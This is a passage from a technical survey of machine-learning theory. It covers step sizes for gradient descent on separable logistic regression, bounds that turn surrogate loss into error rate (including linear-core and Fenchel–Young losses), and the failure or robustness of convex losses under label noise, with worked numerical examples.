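Wu and colleagues' bound on the length of the oscillating phase grows in proportion to the step size, but in experiments the phase often hardly grows at all. Crawshaw and Liu explained this for data with two features. The region of low loss is then a wedge around the direction u that widens with distance from the origin. Until the loss settles, the weights keep jumping over this wedge, so each jump must be at least as long as the wedge is wide. Each jump also multiplies the weights' distance from the origin by at least 1 + γ². But the gradient is never longer than 1, so no jump is longer than s, and beyond a distance of s/γ the wedge is too wide to jump. After the first step the weights are at a distance of at least sγ/2. The number of jumps therefore depends on the ratio of these two distances, in which s cancels. The phase lasts at most a constant times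 n/γ + ln(1/γ)/γ² steps, and Crawshaw and Liu found data sets that need nearly as many.

They conjectured that the phase is independent of s for any number of features. In a random search, with 4,096 data sets for each setting and up to 128 features, the phase never took more than about 60 steps. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, October 2026) refuted the conjecture. With d features, the longest possible phase grows like ln s raised to the power min(n, d) - 2. In the paper's hard cases, an example with a large margin has almost no effect on the updates until the other examples have slowly reduced its margin. This can repeat about ln s times, and each additional example and feature allows another level of repetition. The loss can keep oscillating even after every example is on the right side. Random data sets are unlikely to have the structure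 of these hard cases.

This result is consistent with Musat and Boumal's. On any fixed data set, the phase stops growing once s is above a threshold, but the threshold depends on how close the perceptron's scores come to a tie, and Wen and colleagues use a new data set for each s. Musat and Boumal prove that with three or more features, no threshold that depends only on n and γ works for every data set.

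Gong and Li, also in October 2026, proved that gradient descent with a constant step size of 1/ε reaches a loss of ε within a constant times (ln(1/ε))^p steps for any number of features. The exponent p depends on γ and on the number of independent directions in the data. For three features and γ = 0.5, their formula gives p = 10. At ε = 10⁻⁶, (ln(1/ε))^10 is about 250 billion, so the bound improves on the 1/T² rate only for extremely small losses. Wen and colleagues' upper bound has an exponent of 1 in this case, but they don't calculate its constant.

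### Steps that grow as the loss falls

The curvature is at most F(w), so the safe step size increases as the loss falls. Gradient descent can therefore divide its step size by the current loss. Zhang and colleagues proved that after 1/γ² steps of size about s/F(w), the average of the weights has a loss of at most exp(-γ²s/4), for any s. For γ = 0.1, 100 steps with s = 5,500 are enough to reach a loss of 10⁻⁶, as are 200 steps with s = 37.

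They call this rate optimal because, on some data sets, every method that combines gradients in the usual way needs on the order of 1/γ² steps just to classify the examples correctly. But the proof requires about exp(1/γ²) examples, which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.1. For data sets of ordinary size, the known lower bounds are much smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also show that if s is small enough for the loss never to rise, the same rule needs at least of order ln(1/ε) steps on some data. So steady descent can still be fast if the steps grow. Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, using a schedule fixed before training starts. If S is γ² times the sum of all step sizes so far, the next step size is S/(2 max(2, ln² S)). This keeps the step size below 1/F(w), so the loss falls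 at every step, and it is at most of order T^(2/3) exp(-cT^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. This is slower than a truly exponential rate, because each further tenfold reduction in the loss takes more steps than the last. The published version has the more accurate title *Stretched Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*. The schedule depends on γ, which we rarely know in advance.

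The table gives the number of steps that each theorem guarantees is enough to reach a loss of 10⁻⁶ when γ = 0.1 and n = 1,000.

| Method | Step size | Steps | Can the loss rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4 | 4.9 billion | no |
| Wu and colleagues | 4,800 | 58 million | yes |
| Kale and colleagues | grows from 1.4 to about a million | 580,000 | no |
| Musat and Boumal | above a threshold that depends on the data | 200,001 | yes |
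| Nesterov's method | 4 | 140,000 | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,500 divided by the loss | 100 | yes |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real runs are usually much shorter. A loss of 10⁻⁶ is also far lower than we need to classify the training set correctly. A misclassified example adds at least ln 2/n to the average loss, so all 1,000 examples are classified correctly once the loss is below ln 2/1,000 ≈ 0.0007. The original perceptron, which updates the weights on one misclassified example at a time, classifies them all correctly after at most 1/γ² = 100 updates.

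### Does a guarantee need steady descent?

The classical argument derives convergence from a loss that falls at every step, but the results above show that this condition is sufficient, not necessary. The subgradient method doesn't need it either, since its guarantee relies on the distance to a good weight vector. The same is true outside classification. According to Wu and colleagues, Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo found a schedule with occasional very long steps, which temporarily raise the loss, that has an error of order 1/T^1.27 for smooth convex functions in general. Steady descent is also not always slow, as Kale and colleagues' schedule shows. The classical rate is slow on separable data because the step size stays fixed at a value chosen for the highest curvature, even as the curvature vanishes.

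On data that is not linearly separable, the curvature doesn't vanish. Suppose four examples all have x = 1, with three labelled +1 and one labelled -1. The average loss has its minimum of 0.56 at w = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The gradient is 1/(1 + exp(-w)) - 3/4, which is close to 1/4 when w is large and close to -3/4 when w is very negative. With a step size of 100, gradient descent starting at w = 12.5 moves to -12.5, 62.5, 37.5 and back to 12.5, and repeats this cycle forever. At w = -12.5, which it reaches once every four steps, the classifier predicts the wrong label for three of the four examples.

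Let λ be the highest curvature at the minimum. If the step size is above 2/λ, gradient descent moves away from the minimum even when it starts very close to it. In the example, λ = 3/16 and 2/λ is about 10.7. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues prove in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) that with one feature and inputs of equal length, as in the example, gradient descent converges to the minimum from any starting point for every step size below 2/λ.

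Gradient descent does not always converge for step sizes below 2/λ. In earlier work, Meng and co-authors had shown that with one feature and inputs of different lengths, convergence from every start is guaranteed only for step sizes below 1/λ. For every γ between 1 and 2, there is a data set on which gradient descent with step size γ/λ can cycle. With two or more features, such data sets exist for every γ between 0 and 2. The constructions add a few very long inputs that the minimiser classifies with large margins. These inputs have almost no effect near the minimum, but they push the weights back whenever the weights enter certain regions. Cycles can also occur when all inputs have the same length. Meng and colleagues built such a data set with 5,000 features, on which gradient descent with a step size of 0.95/λ repeats a cycle of 13 steps. They describe these data sets as extremely skewed.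 If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and we use the exact risk, gradient descent converges for every step size below 2/λ.

If we assume only that inputs have length at most 1, the classical limit of 8 on a constant step size can't be raised. For two examples with the same input of length 1 and opposite labels, the minimum is at a score of 0 and λ is exactly 1/4, so 2/λ is 8. With a step size of 10, the score ends up alternating between 1.78 and -1.78.

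A squared-norm penalty gives the loss a finite minimum even on separable data. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, found that large steps also help with this penalty, reducing the number of steps needed from order κ to order √κ, up to logarithms, where κ is the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. Their result requires separable data. Nesterov's method with a step size of 4 converges at a rate of 1/T² in the number of steps T, whether or not the data are separable.

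## How a small surrogate loss turns into a small error rate

Gradient descent gets close to the lowest logistic loss in far fewer steps than the subgradient method needs for the hinge loss. But the same excess risk allows a much larger excess error under the logistic loss than under the hinge loss. To compare them fairly, we have to fix the excess error and count the steps each method needs to reach it.

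### One percentage point of error

Suppose we want an excess error of at most 0.01. We assume that every feature vector has length at most 1 and that the best weight vector is at distance B from the starting point. We also assume that some linear score is the best score at every input, and that the training set is so large that the empirical risk equals the risk.

To guarantee an excess error rate of at most 0.01 with the hinge loss, an excess risk of 0.01 is enough. After T steps, the optimization error of the subgradient method is at most B/√T, so 10,000 B² steps suffice. With the logistic loss, the excess risk has to fall to 0.01²/2 = 0.00005. The optimization error of gradient descent is at most B²/(8T), so this takes 2,500 B² steps. Nesterov's method needs about 100 B steps.

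For a general target ε, the counts are B²/ε² for the hinge loss and B²/(4ε²) for the logistic loss with gradient descent. Gradient descent converges faster, at a rate of 1/T instead of 1/√T, but the square root in the transfer bound cancels this advantage except for the factor of 4.

That factor is unreliable because B differs between losses. Suppose the only feature is the constant 1 and η = 0.9 for every message. The best weight is 1 under the hinge loss and 2.2 under the logistic loss, so the counts are 10,000 and about 12,000, and the hinge loss now has the lower count. If η = 0.57 for every message, the best logistic weight is 0.28 and the count drops to about 200, though a single step from zero already gives the right sign. The count combines the worst cases for optimisation and transfer, which need not occur on the same data.

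### Curvature at a score of zero

The square root comes from inputs where η is close to 1/2. Take η slightly above 1/2, so that θ = 2η - 1 is small. The best score is then close to 0, and we can replace φ by its slope and curvature there:

C(a) ≈ φ(0) + θ φ′(0) a + φ″(0) a²/2.

The slope term is negative and favours a positive score, but only weakly, because it is multiplied by θ. The curvature term makes any move away from 0 costly. The lowest point is at a = -θ φ′(0)/φ″(0), which gives

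ψ(θ) ≈ θ² φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)).

The logistic loss has a slope of -1/2 and a curvature of 1/4 at zero, so this is θ²/2. The squared hinge has a slope of -2 and a curvature of 2 at zero, so this is θ². Both agree with the exact formulas.

If φ is a straight line from -τ to τ, the curvature term is zero on that interval. Moving the score from 0 to τ lowers C by τ|φ′(0)|θ, so ψ(θ) is at least that large, and the excess error is at most a constant multiple of the excess surrogate risk. Zero curvature only at 0 does not guarantee this linear bound. For a loss that behaves like 1 - m + m⁴ near zero, ψ(θ) is of order θ^(4/3), and the excess error is bounded by a multiple of the excess surrogate risk to the power 3/4.

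The logistic loss has its highest curvature near zero, so the introduction to *Linear-Core Surrogates* is backwards in attributing the square root to curvature that vanishes there. The paper's theorems and later discussion agree with the calculation above.

### Smoothed hinge losses

Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied the trade-off for the smoothed hinge loss

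ln(1 + exp(σ(1 - m)))/σ.

A larger σ brings the loss closer to the hinge but raises its maximum curvature, which is σ/4. Smoother losses have been found to give weaker guarantees on the error rate. This agrees with the exact ψ, for which an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.086 for σ = 1, 0.034 for σ = 5 and 0.013 for σ = 20, compared with 0.010 for the hinge.

Their explicit bound on the excess error is too small, however. For σ = 1 and an excess risk of 0.01, it gives 0.056, but the excess error is 0.086 when every input has η = 0.543 and a score just below zero. The proof treats a sufficient condition for an inequality as if it were necessary.

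We can get a valid bound by trying the score 1/2 in C. This gives ψ(θ) ≥ θ/2 - exp(-σ/2)/σ, so the excess error is at most

2 × excess risk + 2 exp(-σ/2)/σ.

With σ = 20, the last term is less than 0.00001. The curvature at zero shrinks exponentially as σ grows, while the highest curvature, which determines the number of steps, grows in proportion to σ. Moderate smoothing therefore keeps the last term small without greatly increasing the number of steps.

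### Counting steps and calibration together

Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, combined a transfer bound with a bound on the number of training steps. They cover any finite number of classes k and any target loss, and they train on one new random example per step. To bring the excess target loss below ε, it is enough to take more than

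4D²M²/ψ(ε)²

steps, where D bounds the size of the best weights, M bounds the typical size of a gradient, and ψ is now the smallest excess surrogate risk compatible with an excess target loss of ε. Because every step uses a new example, the formula also gives a sufficient number of training examples. It assumes that the model family contains a minimiser of the surrogate risk.

Multiplying a surrogate by 1,000 multiplies ψ by 1,000, which seems to improve the transfer bound, but it also multiplies the gradient bound M by 1,000, so the step count stays the same. Judging a loss therefore requires looking at the size of its gradients as well as its transfer bound.

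Osokin and colleagues calculated ψ(ε) for a quadratic surrogate with k classes. For the ordinary error rate and unconstrained scores, it lies between ε²/(4k) and ε²/(2k), so the number of steps grows like k²/ε⁴. With two classes and ε = 0.01, the worst case is about 26 billion times D²M² steps. In their examples where k is exponentially large, such as labelling whole sequences, an inconsistent surrogate can reach moderate accuracy exponentially faster than a consistent one.

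The fourth power of 1/ε arises because random examples limit the guarantee to a 1/√T rate, however smooth the loss is, so a smooth loss no longer has a fast rate to offset the square root. The same is true of the logistic loss, whose random-example bound B/√T has to reach 0.00005. That takes 400 million B² steps, compared with 10,000 B² for the hinge loss. These are upper bounds, and an analysis that uses curvature can reduce the logistic figure.

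### Linear for flat pieces, square root for curved losses

In *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) proved two theorems that hold for any target loss with finitely many possible predictions.

Their positive result is that every consistent polyhedral loss has a linear transfer bound. For a margin loss with two classes, this follows from the shape of ψ. The conditional risk C is made of straight pieces, so its minimum is at one of finitely many kinks. At each fixed kink, C is a linear function of η, so ψ(θ) is the largest of finitely many linear functions of θ. Since ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(θ) > 0 for every θ > 0, the piece starting at θ = 0 must have a positive slope.

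That slope can be small. A polyhedral loss with thousands of tiny linear pieces that follow the logistic curve also has a linear bound, but the bound's constant is huge, and at practical accuracies the loss behaves like the logistic loss.

The negative result applies to surrogates that are locally strongly convex (their curvature is positive everywhere) and whose gradients change at a bounded rate in every bounded region. For these losses, no transfer bound can be better than a constant times the square root of the excess risk, once that risk is small. Because these conditions are local, the exponential loss meets them even though its curvature has neither a positive minimum nor a finite maximum over the whole line, which explains why it behaves like the logistic loss.

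Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, weakened the conditions for margin losses, requiring only that the loss be convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a negative slope and a positive curvature at zero. The transfer rate is then a square root, with matching upper and lower bounds. They proved the same rate for several common multi-class losses, including cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to many classes and is the loss most neural networks use.

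### Between the two theorems

These theorems don't rule out a linear transfer for a convex loss that is smooth overall but straight around zero, though several researchers took them to mean that no smooth convex loss could have one.

Nesterov's rounded hinge falls in this gap. Let μ, the width of the rounded part, be 1/2. The loss is then 0 for margins above 1, (1 - m)² between 1/2 and 1, and 3/4 - m below 1/2, and β is 2. The conditional risk is 3/4 - θ/2 at a score of 1/2 and 3/4 at a score of 0. Therefore ψ(θ) ≥ θ/2, and the excess error is at most twice the excess risk.

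This kind of rounding, known as Huber smoothing, replaces the linear rate with a square root only when the rounding reaches a score of zero. With μ = 1 it does, and ψ(θ) becomes θ²/(1 + θ). *Linear-Core Surrogates* makes the broader objection that Huber smoothing generally replaces the linear rate with a square root.

### Adding the error rate to the entropy

Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses via Convolutional Fenchel–Young Losses*, found a method that works for every target with finitely many predictions. They start from the lowest conditional risk H(η) instead of the loss. For the logistic loss, H(η) is the entropy of the label. They add the lowest possible error rate, min(η, 1 - η), to H(η) and construct the loss whose lowest conditional risk is this sum.

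A Fenchel-Young loss is a loss built from a convex function of the probabilities, here -H. The construction turns that function into a function of the scores, called its conjugate. When two functions of the probabilities are added, their conjugates combine by infimal convolution, which splits the scores between the two functions in the way that gives the lowest total. For two classes the result is

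φ(m) = the minimum over p from 0 to 1 of ln(exp(1 - p) + exp(p - m)).

Here p is the weight on the true label and 1 - p is the weight on the other one. Without the weights, the loss would be the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(-m)). For a margin between -1 and 1, the minimum is at p = (1 + m)/2, where the two exponentials are equal, and the loss is the straight line ln 2 + (1 - m)/2. For larger margins p stays at 1, and for smaller margins it stays at 0. Beyond the straight part, the loss is a logistic curve shifted sideways by 1.

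The prediction rule is to choose the label with the largest weight. With this loss and ordinary classification error, that is the label with the highest score, for any number of classes. For other targets, the label with the largest weight may not have the highest score.

The linear bound follows from an exact split of the excess conditional risk into two parts:

- the excess logistic risk of the shifted scores, which is never negative;
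- the average excess error of the possible predictions, using the weights.

A message without links from a stranger has η = 0.4. If its score is 0.2, the weight on spam is 0.6. Predicting spam has an excess error of 0.2 and predicting ordinary mail has none, so the weighted average of the excess errors is 0.12. The shifted scores are equal, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 instead of 0.4 and adds 0.02, so the excess risk is 0.14. The predicted label always has a weight of at least 1/2, so its excess error, here 0.2, is at most twice the excess risk.

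With N possible predictions, the largest weight is at least 1/N, so the factor becomes N. If each document can have any combination of 20 tags, N is about a million. Cao and colleagues show that when the target is the number of wrong tags, at most 21 of the weights need to be positive, which reduces the factor to 21. If we draw the prediction at random according to the weights, the factor is 1.

For many targets, computing each gradient requires solving a small minimisation problem to find the weights. With K classes and the ordinary error rate, sorting the scores is enough.

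### A straight core with smooth tails

In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong write the loss down directly. The tails on either side of the straight part are rescaled copies of a smooth convex function, chosen so that the slopes match. With logistic tails, the loss is

- 2 ln(1 + exp(1 - m)) when m > 1;
- 1 - m + 2 ln 2 when m is between -1 and 1;
- 2 + 2 ln(1 + exp(-1 - m)) when m < -1.

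This loss is exactly twice the two-class loss of Cao and colleagues, although Mohri and Zhong's family also allows other tails. The conditional risk is lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0 by exactly θ, so ψ(θ) ≥ θ. This gives the same linear bound as for the hinge loss, with the excess error at most the excess risk. In fact, ψ(θ) equals θ plus twice the value of ψ(θ) for the logistic loss.

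The loss also lets us estimate probabilities, which the hinge loss does not. For η > 1/2 the best score is 1 + ln(η/(1 - η)), so a score of 3.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.9. For a score between -1 and 1 the estimate is 1/2. An earlier conjecture was that no loss could have both a probability estimate and a linear transfer bound, but Cao and colleagues point out that their construction provides both.

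For an excess error of 0.01, we can calculate the step counts from the highest curvature β, using the error bounds βB²/(2T) for gradient descent and 2βB²/(T + 1)² for Nesterov's method.

| Loss | β | Excess risk needed | Gradient or subgradient steps | Accelerated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none | 0.01 | 10,000 B² | not applicable |
| Squared hinge | 2 | 0.0001 | 10,000 B² | 200 B |
| Logistic | 1/4 | 0.00005 | 2,500 B² | 100 B |
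| Rounded hinge, μ = 1/2 | 2 | 0.005 | 200 B² | 28 B |
| Linear-core logistic | 1/2 | 0.01 | 25 B² | 10 B |

B again depends on the loss. With one constant feature and η = 0.9 everywhere, the best weight is 3.2 for the linear-core loss and 0.94 for the rounded hinge. The counts are then about 260 for the linear-core loss and 180 for the rounded hinge, both far below the 12,000 for the logistic loss.

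All these counts assume that the model can reach the best score at every input. Mohri and Zhong's theorems apply to sets of models that can give any score to any input, which a linear model with a few features can't do.

The linear-core loss no longer has an advantage over the hinge when each step uses one random example. A version that stays linear for all margins below 1 has slopes of at most 1, so its bound is 10,000 B² steps, the same as for the hinge.

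### What the experiments measured

Mohri and Zhong checked the transfer rates on a biased coin, a problem with a single input whose label is positive with probability η = 1/2 + δ, for δ between 0.0001 and 0.1. They computed the excess error and the excess surrogate risk exactly and plotted the first against the second on logarithmic axes. The slope was about 1 for the linear-core loss and about 0.5 for the logistic loss. The check involved no training or data, so it confirms the formulas but doesn't show any gain in practice.

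They then varied the half-width τ of the straight part. The slope stayed at 1 for every τ from 0.1 to 5. As τ shrank towards 0.00001, the curve moved towards that of the logistic loss. This was expected, because the transfer bound is the excess risk divided by τ.

In a small synthetic classification problem with a squared-norm penalty and a fixed step size, stochastic training kept oscillating with the hinge loss but converged to high precision with the linear-core loss.

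The most practical test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Mohri and Zhong changed some of the training labels, with ambiguous images more likely to get a wrong label, and trained a ResNet-18 neural network for 50 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. They tuned the parameter of generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels, separately for each noise level.

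| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Linear-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20 | 83.23 | 84.24 |
| 30% | 77.83 | 77.90 | 80.52 |
| 40% | 72.88 | 72.93 | 75.49 |
| 50% | 61.08 | 61.14 | 63.57 |
| 60% | 37.50 | 37.57 | 39.86 |

At 40% noise, the linear-core loss is 2.6 points better than cross-entropy. The gain is consistent across noise levels, but the table doesn't include the variation between runs or results for the hinge loss. This version of the linear-core loss is linear for all margins below 1, as the hinge is, so the comparison can't show whether the smooth tail helped.

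Mohri and Zhong's explanation is that the constant slope keeps the network from adjusting to mislabelled images. But in their measurements, mislabelled images had slopes between 0.6 and 1 under cross-entropy and about 1 under the linear-core loss, so the linear-core loss did not reduce their influence on training. The more likely explanation is that correctly labelled images near the boundary now have as much influence as the mislabelled ones.

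Their largest speed-up was in sequence tagging, where a model assigns a label to every word in a sentence. At every step, a structured support vector machine searches for the worst competing sequence of labels, which takes time proportional to the square of the number of labels. The linear-core method samples competing sequences at random instead. On synthetic data with 400 labels, it processed each batch 23 times faster. Mohri and Zhong also compared it with a conditional random field, which applies the logistic loss to whole sequences, on English text with the number of labels artificially increased to 4,000. The linear-core method reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds, compared with 78.4 seconds for the conditional random field, a factor of 17.

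These speed-ups come from sampling, not from the shape of the loss. We could also sample a sum of ordinary hinge losses over the same pairs of sequences, because a random subgradient is correct on average.

Mohri and Zhong's bounds also have a scale problem like the one Osokin and colleagues described. Their linear transfer bound applies to a loss summed over all competing sequences, while their bound on the sampling noise applies to the average. Dividing the loss by the number of sequences to get the average multiplies the transfer constant by the same number. With 200 labels and sentences of 20 words, as in one of their experiments, that number is 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶.

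### Does the straight core cost accuracy on finite data?

So far we have assumed an unlimited training set. With n examples, the minimiser of the empirical risk also has a sampling error, which curvature helps to reduce. Frongillo and Waggoner say that the excess surrogate risk usually falls at a rate of 1/√n for polyhedral losses and 1/n for smooth, curved losses. The transfer to the error rate leaves the first rate unchanged and takes the square root of the second, so both become 1/√n. They point out that an earlier analysis ranking the hinge above the logistic loss had assumed the same surrogate rate for both.

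The linear-core loss can't have curvature everywhere. Cao and colleagues note that Frongillo and Waggoner's negative theorem rules out a loss that is smooth, strongly convex and linear in its transfer. Smoothness alone gives less. According to a result by Nathan Srebro and colleagues that Mahdavi and colleagues use, the sampling error of a smooth loss is of order

βB²/n + √(R* βB²/n),

ignoring logarithms, where R* is the lowest surrogate risk in the model family. With β = 1/2, B = 10 and a million examples, this is 0.00005 if R* is zero and about 0.005 if R* is 0.5. The fast rate therefore needs nearly noise-free labels. In that case the logistic loss also has an almost linear transfer bound, so the linear-core loss has no advantage in its rate.

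The biased coin is an example with noisy labels. We observe n flips and minimise the average loss. For the hinge, logistic and linear-core losses, the sign of the best score is the majority outcome, so all three give the same predictions and the same error rate. With 10,000 flips, the expected excess error is at most 0.0017. It reaches this maximum when η is about 0.504, where the majority outcome in the sample is the less likely one 23% of the time.

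The excess logistic risk is typically 1/(2n) = 0.00005, so the transfer bound limits the excess error to 0.01. The excess linear-core risk averages about 0.0035, 70 times the logistic figure, because a wrong majority moves the score from one end of the straight part to the other. But its transfer bound limits the excess error to 0.0035, which is closer to the true value.

The straight core thus loses the 1/n rate for the surrogate risk only where η is close to 1/2. If η = 0.9, a wrong majority almost never occurs after 100 flips, the scores are in the curved tail, and the excess linear-core risk is typically about 1/n. Near η = 1/2, the faster rate would not improve the predictions, because when η is within about 1/√n of 1/2, n flips aren't enough to tell reliably which outcome is more likely. No method can therefore guarantee an excess error below a constant times 1/√n for every coin.

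## Restricted models and wrong labels

The transfer bounds assume that the model can give any score to any input. A linear model can't, because changing one weight changes the scores of all inputs. The linear model that minimises a calibrated loss can therefore be a far worse classifier than the best linear model, even with unlimited data and exact training. Wrong labels make this more likely.

### Ten examples

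Suppose the score is f(x) = wx, with one weight and no constant term. The training set has nine examples at x = 1 with the label +1 and one example at x = 20 with the label -1. Every positive w is right on the nine and wrong on the tenth, an error rate of 10%. The average hinge loss is

(9 max(0, 1 - w) + max(0, 1 + 20w)) / 10.

The average loss is 1 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.945 at w = -0.05. Moving w from 0 to -0.05 raises the loss on nine of the ten examples by 0.05 each but lowers the loss on the tenth from 1 to 0. The resulting classifier is wrong on those nine examples, which are 90% of the data.

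Every other convex calibrated loss also gives a negative w. The slope of the average loss at w = 0 is φ′(0) times the average of yx, which is (9 - 20)/10 = -1.1. Since φ′(0) is negative, the slope is positive, and a convex function with a positive slope at 0 has its minimum to the left of 0. For the logistic loss, the minimum is at about w = -0.06. The 0-1 loss depends only on the sign of the score, but at w = 0 an example at x = 20 contributes twenty times as much to the surrogate's slope, in magnitude, as an example at x = 1.

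If f could be any function, minimising the hinge loss would give scores of 1 at x = 1 and -1 at x = 20, with no mistakes. Adding a constant term would also be enough here, since a threshold between 1 and 20 separates the labels. Ben-David and colleagues use a symmetric data set where a constant term doesn't help. In one version, 49.5% of the examples are at x = 0.01 with the label +1 and 49.5% are at x = -0.01 with the label -1. Another 0.5% are at x = -1 with the label +1, and the last 0.5% are at x = 1 with the label -1. A positive weight misclassifies 1% of the data. But the average of yx is 0.0099 - 0.01 = -0.0001, so the weight that minimises the surrogate loss is negative and misclassifies 99%. Its average hinge loss is 0.9999, compared with 1 for a weight of zero.

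Ben-David and colleagues also state that a convex loss works on all linearly separable data exactly when it is calibrated. That is true of losses that never increase with the margin and have a lower limit, but not of the square loss. Take four examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and 100 with labels -1, -1, +1 and +1. The square loss is lowest at f(x) = 0.0137x - 0.354, which is negative at x = 2 and so misclassifies that example. A steeper line would have a higher loss because its margin at x = 100 would be too large.

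### Why the hinge is the safest convex loss

Suppose all scores lie between -B and B, and let ν be the smallest share of examples that any linear classifier leaves with a margin below 1. The hinge minimiser's error rate is then at most (B + 1)ν. Ben-David and colleagues proved that for every convex loss, some data set with the same B and ν leads to an error rate of at least (B + 1)ν/2, or 1/2 if that is smaller.

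Other losses can do much worse than the hinge loss. If B is 999 and one example in a million violates the margin, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1%, while the worst case is at least 0.78% for the squared hinge and at least 12.5% for the exponential loss. An example with a score of 999 on the wrong side has a loss of 1,000 under the hinge, a million under the squared hinge and about 10⁴³⁴ under the exponential loss, so the minimiser misclassifies many ordinary examples to avoid it. The lower bound for the logistic loss grows in proportion to B, as it does for the hinge. Curvature speeds up training but is a weakness here, because the worst case grows at least in proportion to B² for any loss whose curvature has a positive minimum.

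### Random label noise

Flipping every label with the same probability q, where 0 < q < 1/2, doesn't change the more likely label at any input, but it can still make a linear classifier trained with a convex loss fail, even with unlimited data. Long and Servedio proved this in 2010 to explain why AdaBoost often does badly on noisy data, and they restate the theorem in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021). It covers every convex loss that never increases with the margin, has a continuous derivative that is negative at 0, and tends to 0 for large margins. For each such loss and each q, there is a linearly separable distribution on three points where the linear classifier that minimises the loss on the noisy data has an error rate of 1/2 on the clean data.

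*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes a dataset of four examples whose true labels are all +1. One example is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, -γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), for a small γ. The weight vector (1, 0) gives each example a margin of at least γ.

With γ = 0.01, q = 10% and the logistic loss, the best score at all three points is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The points near the origin would all get this score only if the first weight were 220. The example at (1, 0) would then have a score of 220, and its flipped copies, a tenth of its total, would each have a loss of 220. So the first weight stays small, and the scores near the origin depend mostly on the second weight. The example at (γ, 5γ) pulls this weight up with a strength of 5, and the two at (γ, -γ) pull it down with a combined strength of 2. The minimum is at about (2.3, 18.8), where both examples at (γ,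 -γ) have a margin of -0.16, so the classifier is wrong on half of the clean data.

The theorem excludes the hinge loss because of its kink, but on the same data the hinge loss has its minimum at the weights (1, 19.8), which also misclassify both examples at (γ, -γ).

Mansour and colleagues argue that the linear model causes the failure, whereas most researchers had taken the theorem to mean that convex losses cannot handle label noise. They designed a boosting algorithm that can build linear classifiers, decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules while minimising the same kinds of loss. On these data it fails with linear classifiers, but with each of the other models it finds the best classifier at any noise level. Calibration predicts this, since a tree can give each of the three points its own score. A linear classifier can also label these points perfectly, but it cannot give all three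 the score of 2.2, which became the best score only when the labels became noisy.

The theorem also depends on fixing the loss first and then picking a margin γ small enough to make it fail. If we know the margin and the noise rate in advance, we can choose the loss to suit them. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that minimizing one convex loss then finds an accurate linear classifier efficiently, because the average effect of the noise on each label is known.

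### Losses that random noise doesn't affect

Some losses need no such adjustment. A loss is symmetric if φ(m) + φ(-m) equals the same constant C for every m. Flipping a label changes an example's loss from φ(m) to C - φ(m), so a model whose clean risk is R has the noisy risk

(1 - q)R + q(C - R) = (1 - 2q)R + qC.

For q < 1/2, the noisy risk rises with the clean risk R, so the two have the same minimiser in any family of models, whether or not the family contains the best scores. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) gives the condition on the loss, that its values for the two labels sum to a constant C, and notes that the 0-1 loss meets it. The sigmoid loss also meets it, with C = 1. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the argument to k classes, for uniform noise below (k - 1)/k.

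A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line, because the symmetry condition φ(m) = C - φ(-m) makes it concave as well. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proposed φ(m) = 1 - m and called it the unhinged loss, since it is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) confirms that this is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and shifting. The unhinged loss has no lower bound, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover it.

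Because the loss has no lower limit, training needs a cap on the length of the weights. The best weights under the cap point in the direction of the average of yx, the same quantity that gave the wrong sign in the ten-example problem. Long and Servedio give a separable example with clean labels, all +1. A quarter of the data is at (1, 0), a quarter is at (γ, √(1 - γ²)) and half is at (γ, -2γ). For γ = 0.05, the average is (0.29, 0.20), and its score at the third point is -0.006, so the classifier is wrong on half of the data. The robustness theorem implies only that noise does not make this any worse.

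van Rooyen and colleagues also show that a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty gives the same classifier as the unhinged loss. If the penalty keeps all scores between -1 and 1, the hinge loss is simply 1 - m. Strong penalties therefore protect most standard methods from random noise, but only by turning them into this cruder classifier. It often does reasonably well on natural data, and Long and Servedio connect this to its close relation to naive Bayes, which models each class as a round cloud of points.

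*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proposes a compromise, a convex "barrier hinge" loss that is not symmetric everywhere but still benefits from symmetry. Its experiments also illustrate the problem with a loss that has no lower bound.

Noise that varies with the input is harder to handle, but bounded symmetric losses still have a guarantee. Suppose the flipping probability is at most q everywhere and some model in the family has a clean risk of ρ. The factor 1 - 2q(x) in the noisy risk now depends on x and lies between 1 - 2q and 1, so the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 - 2q). With the sigmoid loss, ρ = 0.02 and q = 30%, this bound is 0.05. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* also gives a version for several classes. The bound applies to the exact minimiser, which no known efficient method always finds.

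### Noise that depends on the input

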